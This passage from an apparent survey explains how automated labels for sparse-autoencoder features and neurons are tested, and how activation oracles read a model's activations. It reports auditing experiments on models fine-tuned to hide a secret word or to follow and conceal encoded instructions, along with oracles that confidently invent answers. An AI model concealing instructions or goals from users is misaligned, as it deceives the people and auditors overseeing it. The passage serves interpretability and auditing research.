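Tests on random networks show that uninteresting features can get good scores. Separately, Oikarinen and colleagues directly tested whether scores can reveal a wrong label. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

The label "dog" fits only two of the three pictures that activate the neuron, so its recall is 0.67. Its precision is 1, because every dog activates the neuron. The label "animal" fits all three active pictures, so its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.5. The label "pet" scores 1 on both measures, so precision alone can't distinguish it from "dog", and recall alone can't distinguish it from "animal".

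They use two tests to apply this idea to any score. The *missing-labels test* randomly deletes half of the list of inputs that match a neuron's concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test*, described in the previous section, doubles the length of the list by adding random false matches. A sound score should fall in both tests.

The middle columns of the table show how the scores change for an imaginary neuron that is active on 100 of 10,000 inputs. Its label fits exactly those 100 at first, and every score starts at 1. The label fits only 50 of them after the first kind of damage, and all 100 plus 100 others after the second. The last two columns give the share of real neurons and other units, in image and language models, whose score fell by more than 0.001 in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

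| Score | Half the matches missing | Twice as many matches | Fell in missing-labels test | Fell in extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.995 | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

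Accuracy barely changes in either test, because 9,800 of the 10,000 inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the damaged label, and the label is correct on all of them. Balanced accuracy barely changes when false matches are added, for the same reason that detection misses broad labels. If the neuron were active on 10 inputs instead of 100, balanced accuracy would fall by 0.0005 instead of 0.005, which is below the threshold. Many sparse autoencoder features activate even less often than that.

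To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests and in simulations with ideal neurons. Of the 18 scores Oikarinen and colleagues examined, five passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) and intersection over union. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. AUROC, the measure in Heap's study, failed the extra-labels test.

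Correlation passed only when the inputs were a fair sample. With OpenAI's mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts, the correlation score fell for just 60% of units in the extra-labels test. The formula was the same, but any score behaves like recall when it is computed mostly on strongly activating inputs.

The opposite bias affects scores that compare a neuron's average activation on matching and non-matching inputs. A random half of the matching inputs has about the same average as the whole set, so deleting half the matches hardly changes the score. Tests that use examples generated from the label have a similar weakness. If a neuron responds to all pets and its label is "dog", every generated example will contain a dog, so the test won't show that the neuron also responds to cats.

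A real label that is too broad usually covers related things, as "animal" does, rather than a random mix. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead of random additions, and the results were essentially the same.

They also compared the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is chance. Correlation did best, at 0.88. Balanced accuracy reached 0.80, recall 0.67, and correlation on OpenAI's kind of sample 0.66. Correlation still made errors, and passing both damage tests is only a minimum requirement.

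### Giving features one another's labels

An easier check is to score each feature with a label written for a different one. Chen did this for 49 GPT-2 features, using passages cut at random positions so that the predicting model couldn't use position to guess which token was active. A commercial model's predictions had a mean correlation with the real activations of 0.331 when it used the correct labels and 0.013 when it used the swapped ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. On these passages, the scores clearly depended on the content of the labels.

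Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the best score that any rule can get while ignoring the label. This comparison would have exposed the easy fuzzing items on Neuronpedia. But even a label that is much too broad can beat one swapped in from another feature if the two features are unrelated.

The swapped-label test is harder to pass when features resemble each other. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies it to a model that controls a robot. The original labels scored higher than swapped ones in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.17 AUROC on average. But for one feature that is active while the robot carries objects, the label scored 0.97 and the swapped labels 0.92. Other features on the same task respond to similar movements, so the label was accurate but hardly specific to that feature. The study treats its labels as supported on average and each individual label as a hypothesis.

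Swapping labels can also give an unclear result when scores vary a lot. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) labels each feature with several concepts. Reassigning these labels consistently lowered the difference in average activation, but most of the drops were not statistically significant.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 positive results.

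*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs a similar correction, and that counting tests is not enough. Many methods, including sparse autoencoders, give results on random networks that are well above chance. Chance is then the wrong comparison. The paper proposes to run the same analysis on a set of random networks with the same architecture and to calculate

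p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. If the trained network beats all of 20 random ones, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the 5% threshold.

Comparison with untrained networks changed the conclusion of an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. A linear probe on any layer's activations could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. But probes on 100 random versions of BERT also did well, and probes on the trained model were not significantly better at any layer. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model as it read their names. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did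 clearly better than the random ones, so training had added information about location.

Doing this for labelled features would mean training an autoencoder on every random network. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of theirs on one graphics processor, so 20 would take ten days. The paper suggests comparisons that need less computation for other methods, such as randomising one block of layers or shuffling the answers that a probe has to predict. Using a fully random network tests whether a result needs training at all, and keeping the trained token vectors in that network tests whether the later layers contribute.

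The paper calls beating a random network "a low bar". Doing so rules out only one explanation of a good result. If a feature responds only to "Hates", the label "third-person singular verbs" is too broad, but it would probably still beat both a random network and a swapped label.

A finding can also be true even if the trained network does no better than a random one. In a third experiment, probes identified parts of speech from BERT's activations, and only the middle layers did significantly better than random ones. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already present in the token vectors and survives even random layers.

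If a feature in a trained model is active only on "papers", the label "the word *papers*" is true of it, even if many random networks have a similar feature. Equal average scores for trained and random networks also don't show that their features are alike. A trained network could have fewer single-token features and more abstract ones, and its average would be the same if the labels were equally good. To find out whether a high-scoring label describes a single-token feature or an abstract one, a researcher has to examine the feature, for example by testing whether it still responds when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

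## Explainers that test their own descriptions

A researcher can test a feature's label by writing new sentences that fit it and checking whether the feature activates. Several newer methods have a language model do this before anyone accepts the label. The explainer proposes a label, a model writes matching text, and whether the label is kept depends on the feature's measured activation when the subject model processes that text. OpenAI tried an early version in which GPT-4 revised labels after seeing counterexamples. This kind of test is good at exposing labels that are too broad, which detection tends to miss, but it is poor at exposing labels that are too narrow and gives no evidence about what a feature causes.

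### Early experimenters

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) describes MAIA, a system that runs experiments on image models. Atkinson and Feucht explain that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, receives a set of tools and a question such as "what does neuron 42 activate for?" It can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new ones, edit them and measure the response to each. For instance, if a neuron responds to a dog in a red collar, GPT-4V can remove the collar and check whether the response drops. MAIA's descriptions were about as good as those of human experts.

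Experiments like these are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that using GPT-4o to describe 100 neurons in each of two image models cost $65 and $116. The first run produced no description for about 10 neurons in one model and 20 in the other.

The explainer's instructions can also bias its labels. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA, but adds a warning that the dogs, cats and grass in the instructions are "not evidence about the current neuron", presumably because such examples had turned up in labels. The prompt also instructs the explainer to say whether experiments confirmed the final label or whether it rests only on the images supplied at the start.

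Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they knew. One kind imitates a neuron that responds to a single topic, and another gives the capital of any country except those in one region. Agents built on language models chose inputs, observed the outputs and wrote descriptions. They did better than methods that can't choose their own inputs, but the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Scores from 2023 are a poor guide to how current models would do, but the agents' tendency to find the general rule and miss the exceptions is still instructive. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, this was probably because they tried too few inputs where the exceptions lay, and giving them relevant inputs at the start helped a good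 deal.

A cheaper approach is to write many labels and keep the best. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. A version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 labels for each neuron, and a second model, trained as a simulator, predicted the neuron's activations from each label on excerpts that the explainer hadn't seen. The label with the highest simulation score won. An earlier illustration with five candidates shows why this helps:

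| Candidate label for one neuron (shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| tokens with capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |

A single attempt could easily have produced the label "official documentation". GPT-4o-mini had been trained on winning labels from an earlier round, so it needed fewer attempts to reach a given score. The procedure cost about five cents per neuron.

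On 100 neurons, the winning labels averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels from a human expert who could revise each one after seeing its score. With an ordinary prompted model as the simulator, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, so the lead didn't depend on the trained simulator. But the test used existing text, and 20 of the 25 excerpts for each neuron were among those that activated it most strongly, so a label that is too broad can win. Choi and colleagues also found "bible" neurons active on text with no biblical content.

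### How SAGE tests a label

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the experimental approach to sparse autoencoder features in language models. GPT-5 fills all four roles in the system (explainer, designer, analyzer and reviewer).

1. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses. At least one must be a negative control, a statement about what should *not* activate the feature.
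2. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature strongly if the hypothesis is right.
3. The subject model reads the text, and the software records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 compares the result with the prediction. It accepts a hypothesis after a strong activation, rejects it after repeated failures, or rewords it after a partial success. If the result flatly contradicts the prediction, it can also keep the hypothesis and try a different text to find out why.
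5. The cycle repeats until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or has used up its turns.
6. GPT-5 reviews the evidence, orders further tests if it finds gaps, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a final label. A feature with two unrelated triggers can get a label with two parts.

One feature in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, a small open model, had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia. SAGE tried "won't" in its second test and "don't" in its tenth, and the feature activated on neither. GPT-5 dropped the broad hypothesis, and the final label describes a detector for the "'t" that follows "can", with moderate activations and some spillover. The original label was a sensible first guess, and more text with "can't" would only have supported it, since "can't" is also a negative contraction.

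Another feature, in Gemma-2-2b, responds to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", got no activation, and added to the label that the feature doesn't respond to everyday uses of "lock".

Some of the final labels sound odd. One feature responds to "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" or "hamster". An explainer looking for a shared topic would be unlikely to find this pattern.

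### SAGE's results

Han and colleagues tested ten random features in each of four layers of three models. The baseline was Neuronpedia's one-pass method, also with GPT-5. For the main score, *generative accuracy*, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone:

generative accuracy = sentences that activate the feature above T / all sentences

T is half the highest activation in the feature's ten strongest excerpts. *Predictive accuracy* is the simulation score on held-out excerpts with high, medium and low activation. The values in the table are averages over the four layers of each model.

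| Subject model | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The one-pass labels for Qwen predicted activations about as well as those for Gemma, but only 17% of the sentences written from the Qwen labels strongly activated the feature. Overly broad labels would produce this pattern. If every held-out excerpt that activates a feature contains "can't", the label "negative contractions" predicts the activity well, and the error appears only when a test sentence uses "won't" instead. Other causes are possible. For example, a short invented sentence may lack context that the feature needs.

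SAGE's gain in generative accuracy is partly built in, because the loop keeps hypotheses whose test texts activate the feature, and the score is based on much the same test. The gain in predictive accuracy is smaller, about 0.07 on average, but predictive accuracy is a more independent test. With ten features per layer, one feature can change a layer's generative accuracy by as much as 0.1. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra computing, since SAGE used about 26,500 tokens or more per turn in a separate experiment. In that experiment, raising the number of starting hypotheses from 5 to 10 increased predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.664, and 15 hypotheses gave 0.667.

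### Training on measured activations

SAGE must rerun its experiments for every feature. *SAEExplainer* uses the experiments to train an explainer that can then label new features without them. The explainer is the instruction-following version of the subject model. The software adds the feature's direction to the explainer's activations at a placeholder in the prompt, much as it would for a verbalizer of whole activations, and provides no excerpts. Some evidence supports using a relative of the subject model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained for the same job, even a much more capable one.

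The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. Preference training then proceeds as follows.

1. For each new feature, the explainer writes six candidate labels.
2. Another language model writes four short texts to match each candidate.
3. The subject model reads the texts, and each candidate's score is the highest activation among its four.
4. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred label. The rejected label is normally the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, so it is often a near miss.
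5. Training makes the preferred label w more likely, relative to the rejected label l, by reducing

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability that the explainer assigns to a label, π₀ is the same probability before this round of training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the explainer can move from its starting point. A second round repeats the process with labels from the improved explainer.

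After training by imitation alone, the explainer labeled one Llama feature "references to naval ships and their specifications". None of the sentences written from that label activated the feature strongly. After the first round of preference training, the label covered shipbuilding and the fates of ship classes, and 80% of the sentences written from it activated the feature strongly. After the second round, the label also covered the Royal Navy and cancelled ships, and all of the sentences did.

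A Gemma feature had a Neuronpedia label about web development and programming instructions, but a sentence about HTML buttons written from that label produced an activation of zero. *SAEExplainer*'s label for the same feature was about the programming language Dart and several terms used with it. A sentence written from this label produced an activation of 135.5, well above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.6. For the "Hates" feature from the first section, *SAEExplainer*'s label was about film titles that include the word, and a list of invented titles produced an activation of 12.4, compared with a recorded maximum of 3.0.

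The new labels clearly include something that triggers each feature, but not every part of them has passed a test. The Dart sentence contains "dart:core", "Zone", "async" and "Future", so it can't show which of them matter. The "Hates" label also mentions "provocative or humorous themes", but a list of absurd film titles would activate the feature whether or not that part is true.

The next table compares *SAEExplainer* with the best alternative on 300 unseen features per layer. The alternatives included Neuronpedia labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *output score* comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three-way test of a feature's effects, on which guessing would score 33%.

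| Subject model and layer | Generative accuracy | Best rival | Output score | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, layer 20 | 46.1% | 40.0% | 71.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-2-9b, layer 31 | 54.5% | 49.4% | 72.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, layer 15 | 58.4% | 55.7% | 76.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, layer 25 | 52.3% | 49.7% | 77.0% | 75.7% |
| Gemma-2-27b, layer 10 | 53.6% | 44.4% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
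| Gemma-2-27b, layer 22 | 26.6% | 18.8% | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Preference training improved the explainer, but many of its labels still fail. Even in the best layer, about four in ten sentences written from its labels didn't strongly activate the feature. The trained explainer also can't detect these failures, because the experiments stop when training ends. Anyone who relies on a particular label would need to test it again.

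### Labels without experiments

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also trained a model to write a label from a feature's direction, but without activation feedback. Their subject models were three sizes of Gemma 3. For training, they collected up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels per autoencoder and had a language model discard those that were vague or didn't fit the excerpts.

*Reference agreement* is the share of test features for which a judge model decides the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. The best version reached 52.3% on a general sample and 56.1% on a sample filtered more strictly for quality. Agreement reached 80.5% on features near the start of the autoencoder's list, which the autoencoder's training favours. The same model scored between 1% and 3% before training, so it learned a good deal about reading directions from training.

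However, agreement is a weak test of truth. "Third-person singular verbs" is specific and fits every excerpt that contains "Hates", so it could well pass the filter. A verbalizer that learned to write such labels would then get full credit for them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer may inherit these errors and that agreement doesn't establish correctness. They suggest that labels from agent-based methods could replace Neuronpedia's in training.

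The score can also count a better label as a mistake. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer's was "forever". The feature always activated most strongly on the word "forever".

Meng and colleagues reversed some directions before giving them to the verbalizer. For a feature labelled "lessons learned", the reversed direction produced "lesson plan". They take this as an indication that the verbalizer captures how meaning changes with a direction's sign. But an autoencoder's features never take negative values, so a reversed direction corresponds to no feature and has no reference label. The verbalizer may have picked up a real property of the direction, or it may write something fluent for any input.

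### Looking only for confirmation

Testing a feature only on text written from its label can't show what else activates it. For example, if a neuron that responds to all pets is labeled "dog", text written from that label will be about dogs, and the test will miss the neuron's response to other pets.

SAGE's main safeguard is the negative control, and the sample tests in its prompt include well-chosen ones. One test pairs "Batteries last for hours" with the negatives "She left for Paris" and "I bought it for $5", which also contain "for" but don't concern duration. The negatives in other tests, "won't" and the lock on the door, are equally close to the labels they test. Sentences about unrelated subjects would have left the feature inactive and given GPT-5 no evidence about the label.

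But GPT-5 chooses the controls, and it starts from the ten strongest excerpts. If a feature also activates weakly on something absent from those excerpts, GPT-5 has no reason to test it. The FIND agents had similar trouble with exceptions that their first inputs didn't cover. GPT-5 also decides whether an activation is strong enough to confirm its own hypothesis, so the verdict isn't entirely objective even though the measurement is.

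*SAEExplainer*'s reward is more lenient, because only one of the four texts has to succeed. The Stanford study's hypothetical neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If two of the four texts mention 2000 and two mention 2001, the highest activation is the same as for a fully correct label. Generative accuracy would reveal the error because half the sentences would fail, but the explainer isn't trained on that score.

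The reward also favours narrow labels. In one layer of Gemma-2-9b, generative accuracy rose and the output score fell as the number of candidates grew from two to ten. *SAEExplainer* attributes this to a trade-off between maximising activation and capturing a feature's broader meaning.

*SAEExplainer*'s automatic tests include texts that should leave the feature inactive, but the prompt asks for sentences "completely unrelated" to the label, so almost any label would pass that part. In a harder test, three people saw a label and two texts on similar subjects, and had to pick the one that activated the feature. Guessing would give an average of 25 correct answers out of 50. They averaged 43.7 with *SAEExplainer*'s labels, compared with 40.7 for Claude's, 37.3 for GPT's and 31.0 for Neuronpedia's default labels.

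One way to reduce the bias is to get the test texts from a source other than the explainer. Ma and colleagues do this in part by finding negative sentences that are similar to sentences that activate the feature. In a later paper, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers try to refute claims that certain features represent reasoning. Such a feature might respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. The researchers test whether inserting tokens is enough to activate the feature, and use a language model to help find counterexamples.

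### Activation is not effect

Han and colleagues describe generative accuracy as a test of "causal validity", and *SAEExplainer* uses the same phrase. Here the cause is the text and the effect is the feature's activation. The test with "won't" helped establish what activates the Qwen feature, but not what Qwen does differently when the feature is active. SAGE does not intervene on features, so its labels provide no evidence about this.

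*SAEExplainer* measures effects with the output score but doesn't train on them. Its *input score* is the share of features that respond more to matching texts than to unrelated ones. In layer 15 of Llama, the first round of preference training raised the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5. The final output score in that layer was 6 points higher than that of GPT-5's labels, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). In layer 22 of Gemma-2-27b, the output score was only 5 points above guessing. In tests at five depths of Gemma-2-9b, the output score also fell in the later layers while the input score held up.

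Meng and colleagues' verbalizer learned to describe a feature's inputs, because its training labels came from activating text. The direction it reads could also carry information about the feature's effect, since the feature adds that direction to the reconstructed activation. But reference agreement doesn't reward correct statements about outputs. Choi and colleagues state the same limit for their neuron labels, which describe "the what, not the how".

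In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes testing a feature's effects by ablation, comparing paired runs with and without the feature to accumulate evidence that it is necessary. Researchers can stop at any point without raising the false positive rate, and a correction limits the share of false discoveries when they test many features at once. This would identify features that matter to the model's output, but a necessary feature can still have the wrong label.

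## Activation oracles, and whether their answers come from the activation

An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer trained to answer questions about the activations it receives, which the subject model computed on one particular text. The questions can be about anything, including what the text was, what the model is about to do, and what it has learned to hide. An oracle nearly always answers, but in one experiment a verbalizer reported facts that the subject model had never learned.

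### Putting an activation into a prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a subject model has registered that a film review is favourable.

1. The subject model reads the review, and software saves its activations at three tokens in layer 18.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
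3. While the oracle processes the prompt, the software inserts the saved activations at the placeholders, in one of the oracle's first layers.
4. The oracle writes its answer token by token, as it would for any other prompt.

The oracle is usually a copy of the subject model with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Starting from a copy helps because the two models then represent things in similar ways. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, it got none of the questions about national currencies right, while a verbalizer built from Llama itself got 79%.

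In early versions, the saved activation replaced the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that this made activations grow excessively during training, so they add the saved activation instead:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. For example, suppose h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), with length 20. Scaled to length 5, v becomes (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). The scaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations. It also discards the length of v, so the oracle can't use any information the length carried.

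### From LatentQA to activation oracles

An unmodified language model can sometimes describe an activation inserted in this way, but it has not been trained on such input. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore trained a verbalizer on 16,732 examples. In a typical example, the subject model is told to talk like a pirate, and the verbalizer has to use the subject model's activations to answer a question about the assistant's manner. A commercial language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers.

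A verbalizer that always received the instruction's activations could learn to just repeat the instruction's words. So in some examples, Pan and colleagues supplied only activations from the conversation that followed, where the instruction still influences the subject model but its words don't appear. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits this training with fixing the problem of unfamiliar input, but notes the limitation that the skill may not carry over to other kinds of activations.

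Karvonen and colleagues tried to widen the skill by training on about a million examples of three types.

- Questions about instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data.
- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true.
- Context prediction, in which the oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to produce the tokens just before or after them. Any text can supply such examples, so nobody has to write answers.

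They made oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle trained on all three types did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

The most demanding tests used subject models that kept secrets. One test used 20 versions of Gemma, each fine-tuned by other researchers to give clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from ordinary Gemma, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival method that inspects a model's internals. In another test, Llama followed instructions hidden in an encoded string and concealed them from the user. The oracle's accuracy was 59%, compared with 52% for the best rival method that inspects internals. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also matched or beat the best method that relies on prompting alone.

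Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong. It was not trained to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even when it has little information.

### What the text alone can explain

In the test by Li and colleagues described in the first section, a control model given the text but no activations tied with a LatentQA verbalizer at 64%. With Ministral as both subject model and verbalizer, the control scored higher, 68% to 61%. Results varied by task. The Llama verbalizer did better than the control at naming an athlete's sport (84% to 76%) and worse at naming a dish's country of origin (45% to 58%).

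A tie doesn't mean that the verbalizer ignored the activations. It had no access to the text, so to answer "dollar" it had to get from the activations that the text mentioned the United States. But it might have recovered only the country's name and supplied the currency itself.

To see how far that route could go, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from the activations that text produced. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This method also averaged 64%, although it used only an imperfect copy of the input recovered from the activations. The benchmark can therefore show that the input text survives in the activations, but not that a verbalizer has read the subject model's knowledge.

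### Facts that only one of the models has learned

Li and colleagues next wrote biographies of imaginary people and trained only the subject model on them. Each person had a country of origin, a favourite food and four other attributes. The subject model then read a prompt with the person's name, and the verbalizer had to supply the attributes from the activations. The biographies came in three versions. In the original, the attributes suited the name, so that a person with a Brazilian-sounding name tended to come from Brazil. The shuffled version broke this link, and the fantasy version used made-up names and attributes.

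| Biographies | Country, verbalizer | Country, text-only control | Food, verbalizer | Food, text-only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 36% | 19% | 13% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer's accuracy fell from 72% to 3% when the attributes were shuffled so that names were no longer a clue, although the subject model had learned the shuffled facts too. In the shuffled case, the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original attributes than with those the subject model had learned. It was guessing from the names, so the 72% is not good evidence that it can read what the subject model has learned.

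The reverse arrangement tests for confabulation more directly. In the following example, the name and the food are invented.

1. A verbalizer trains on biographies which say that Orrin Vask's favourite food is plimmet. The subject model, an ordinary Llama, never sees them.
2. The subject model reads "My name is Orrin Vask", and the software saves the activations.
3. The verbalizer receives these activations and the question "What is this person's favourite food?"
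4. It answers "plimmet".

The answer matches the biography but is false as a description of the subject model, which has never encountered the word. The activations could have supplied at most the name. A faithful verbalizer would score zero on such questions, but the LatentQA verbalizer scored 45% on food and averaged 27% over the six attributes. When the subject model had also learned the facts, the average was 24%, so whether it knew them made no visible difference. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even those guesses used made-up words that only the verbalizer had learned.

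Li and colleagues conclude that general-knowledge questions are a poor test of verbalizers. They recommend testing with facts that only the subject model has learned, or with inputs on which the subject model and the verbalizer would give different answers. Their experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and verbalizers with LatentQA's narrower training.

Oracles with broader training did somewhat better on the same kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues wrote their own version of the shuffled biographies, which their oracles had never seen. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture, and the Claude oracle reached 35%. Guessing from names couldn't have produced these gains, so the oracles were reading some of the facts from the activations, though they were still wrong most of the time. The subject models may be partly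 responsible, because they knew the facts only weakly. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) point out in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that the newer oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, so an oracle can seem to describe a model's state when it is only paraphrasing the text around the activation. In their tests of the Qwen3 oracles, answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and the oracles confidently made up specifics when pressed for them.

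In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the cause by changing the training questions. Training on questions that the activation can't answer rewards guessing, much as the exam-style scoring in the first section does. They made the questions answerable by using text that the subject model had written itself, and chose questions for which repeating the nearby text would not earn credit. These changes reduced invention and vagueness by a modest but statistically significant amount.

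### Five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence

If oracles can't avoid wrong answers, it would help to know which answers are likely to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of estimating this on the secret-word task. The task suits this because the secret word never appears in the text, so an oracle can't work it out from the text or from general knowledge. Without activations, an oracle could be right for at most one word in twenty.

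The experiments used four oracles, built from Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each method ran on 6,000 samples per oracle, one for each combination of 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the subject model and 3 wordings of the question.

- Stated number: the oracle answers and then rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
- Fixed labels: the oracle has to choose among five labels from "very low" to "very high", and the confidence is the probability it gives to "very high".
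- Answer probability: the confidence is the probability that the oracle assigned to the tokens of its answer.
- Agreement: the oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The most frequent answer wins, and its share of the 20 is the confidence.
- Forced choice: the software computes how probable each of the 20 candidate words is as the oracle's answer, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The top word is the answer, and its rescaled probability is the confidence.

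The table reports AUROC and calibration error. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is again chance level. *Calibration error* is the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated within each of ten confidence bands and then averaged, with more weight on bands that contain more answers. For example, the Gemma-2-9B oracle gave a confidence of 100 on nearly every sample and was right 21.7% of the time, so its error is 1 − 0.217, or 0.783.

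| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 53% to 65% | 0.92 to 0.96 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Agreement of 20 answers | 22% to 43% | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Answer probability | 22% to 43% | 0.67 to 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Fixed labels | 22% to 43% | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.07 to 0.43 |
| Stated number | 22% to 43% | 0.40 to 0.53 | 0.56 to 0.78 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. For all four, the oracle's own confidence ratings were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one case where the secret word was "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave a right answer and a wrong one and rated its confidence in both at 100. Measuring confidence by agreement gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

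Forced choice also made the oracles more accurate, and two of them more than doubled their accuracy. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. Instead, the oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle picked the right word under forced choice, so it had extracted more from the activation than its written answer showed.

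Which method to use depends on what the auditor already has.

- With a list of possible answers, forced choice is best.
- Without a list, agreement is the most reliable, with the randomness at its standard setting (a temperature of 1.0).
- Five secret words with known answers are enough to find a better setting for the randomness.
- With more known answers, the auditor can rescale the answer probability, which works about as well and needs one answer instead of 20.

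An auditor can set a confidence threshold and either withhold answers below it or test those cases in other ways. If the auditor kept only the more confident half of the forced-choice answers, at least nine in ten of those kept would be correct for every oracle. Bauer and colleagues reduce invented answers in a similar way, by sampling several answers and keeping only those that recur often enough.

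Forced choice always returns a word from the list, even if the correct answer isn't on it. An auditor searching for an unknown objective has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that this auditor use agreement or answer probability to decide which answers to check by hand first.

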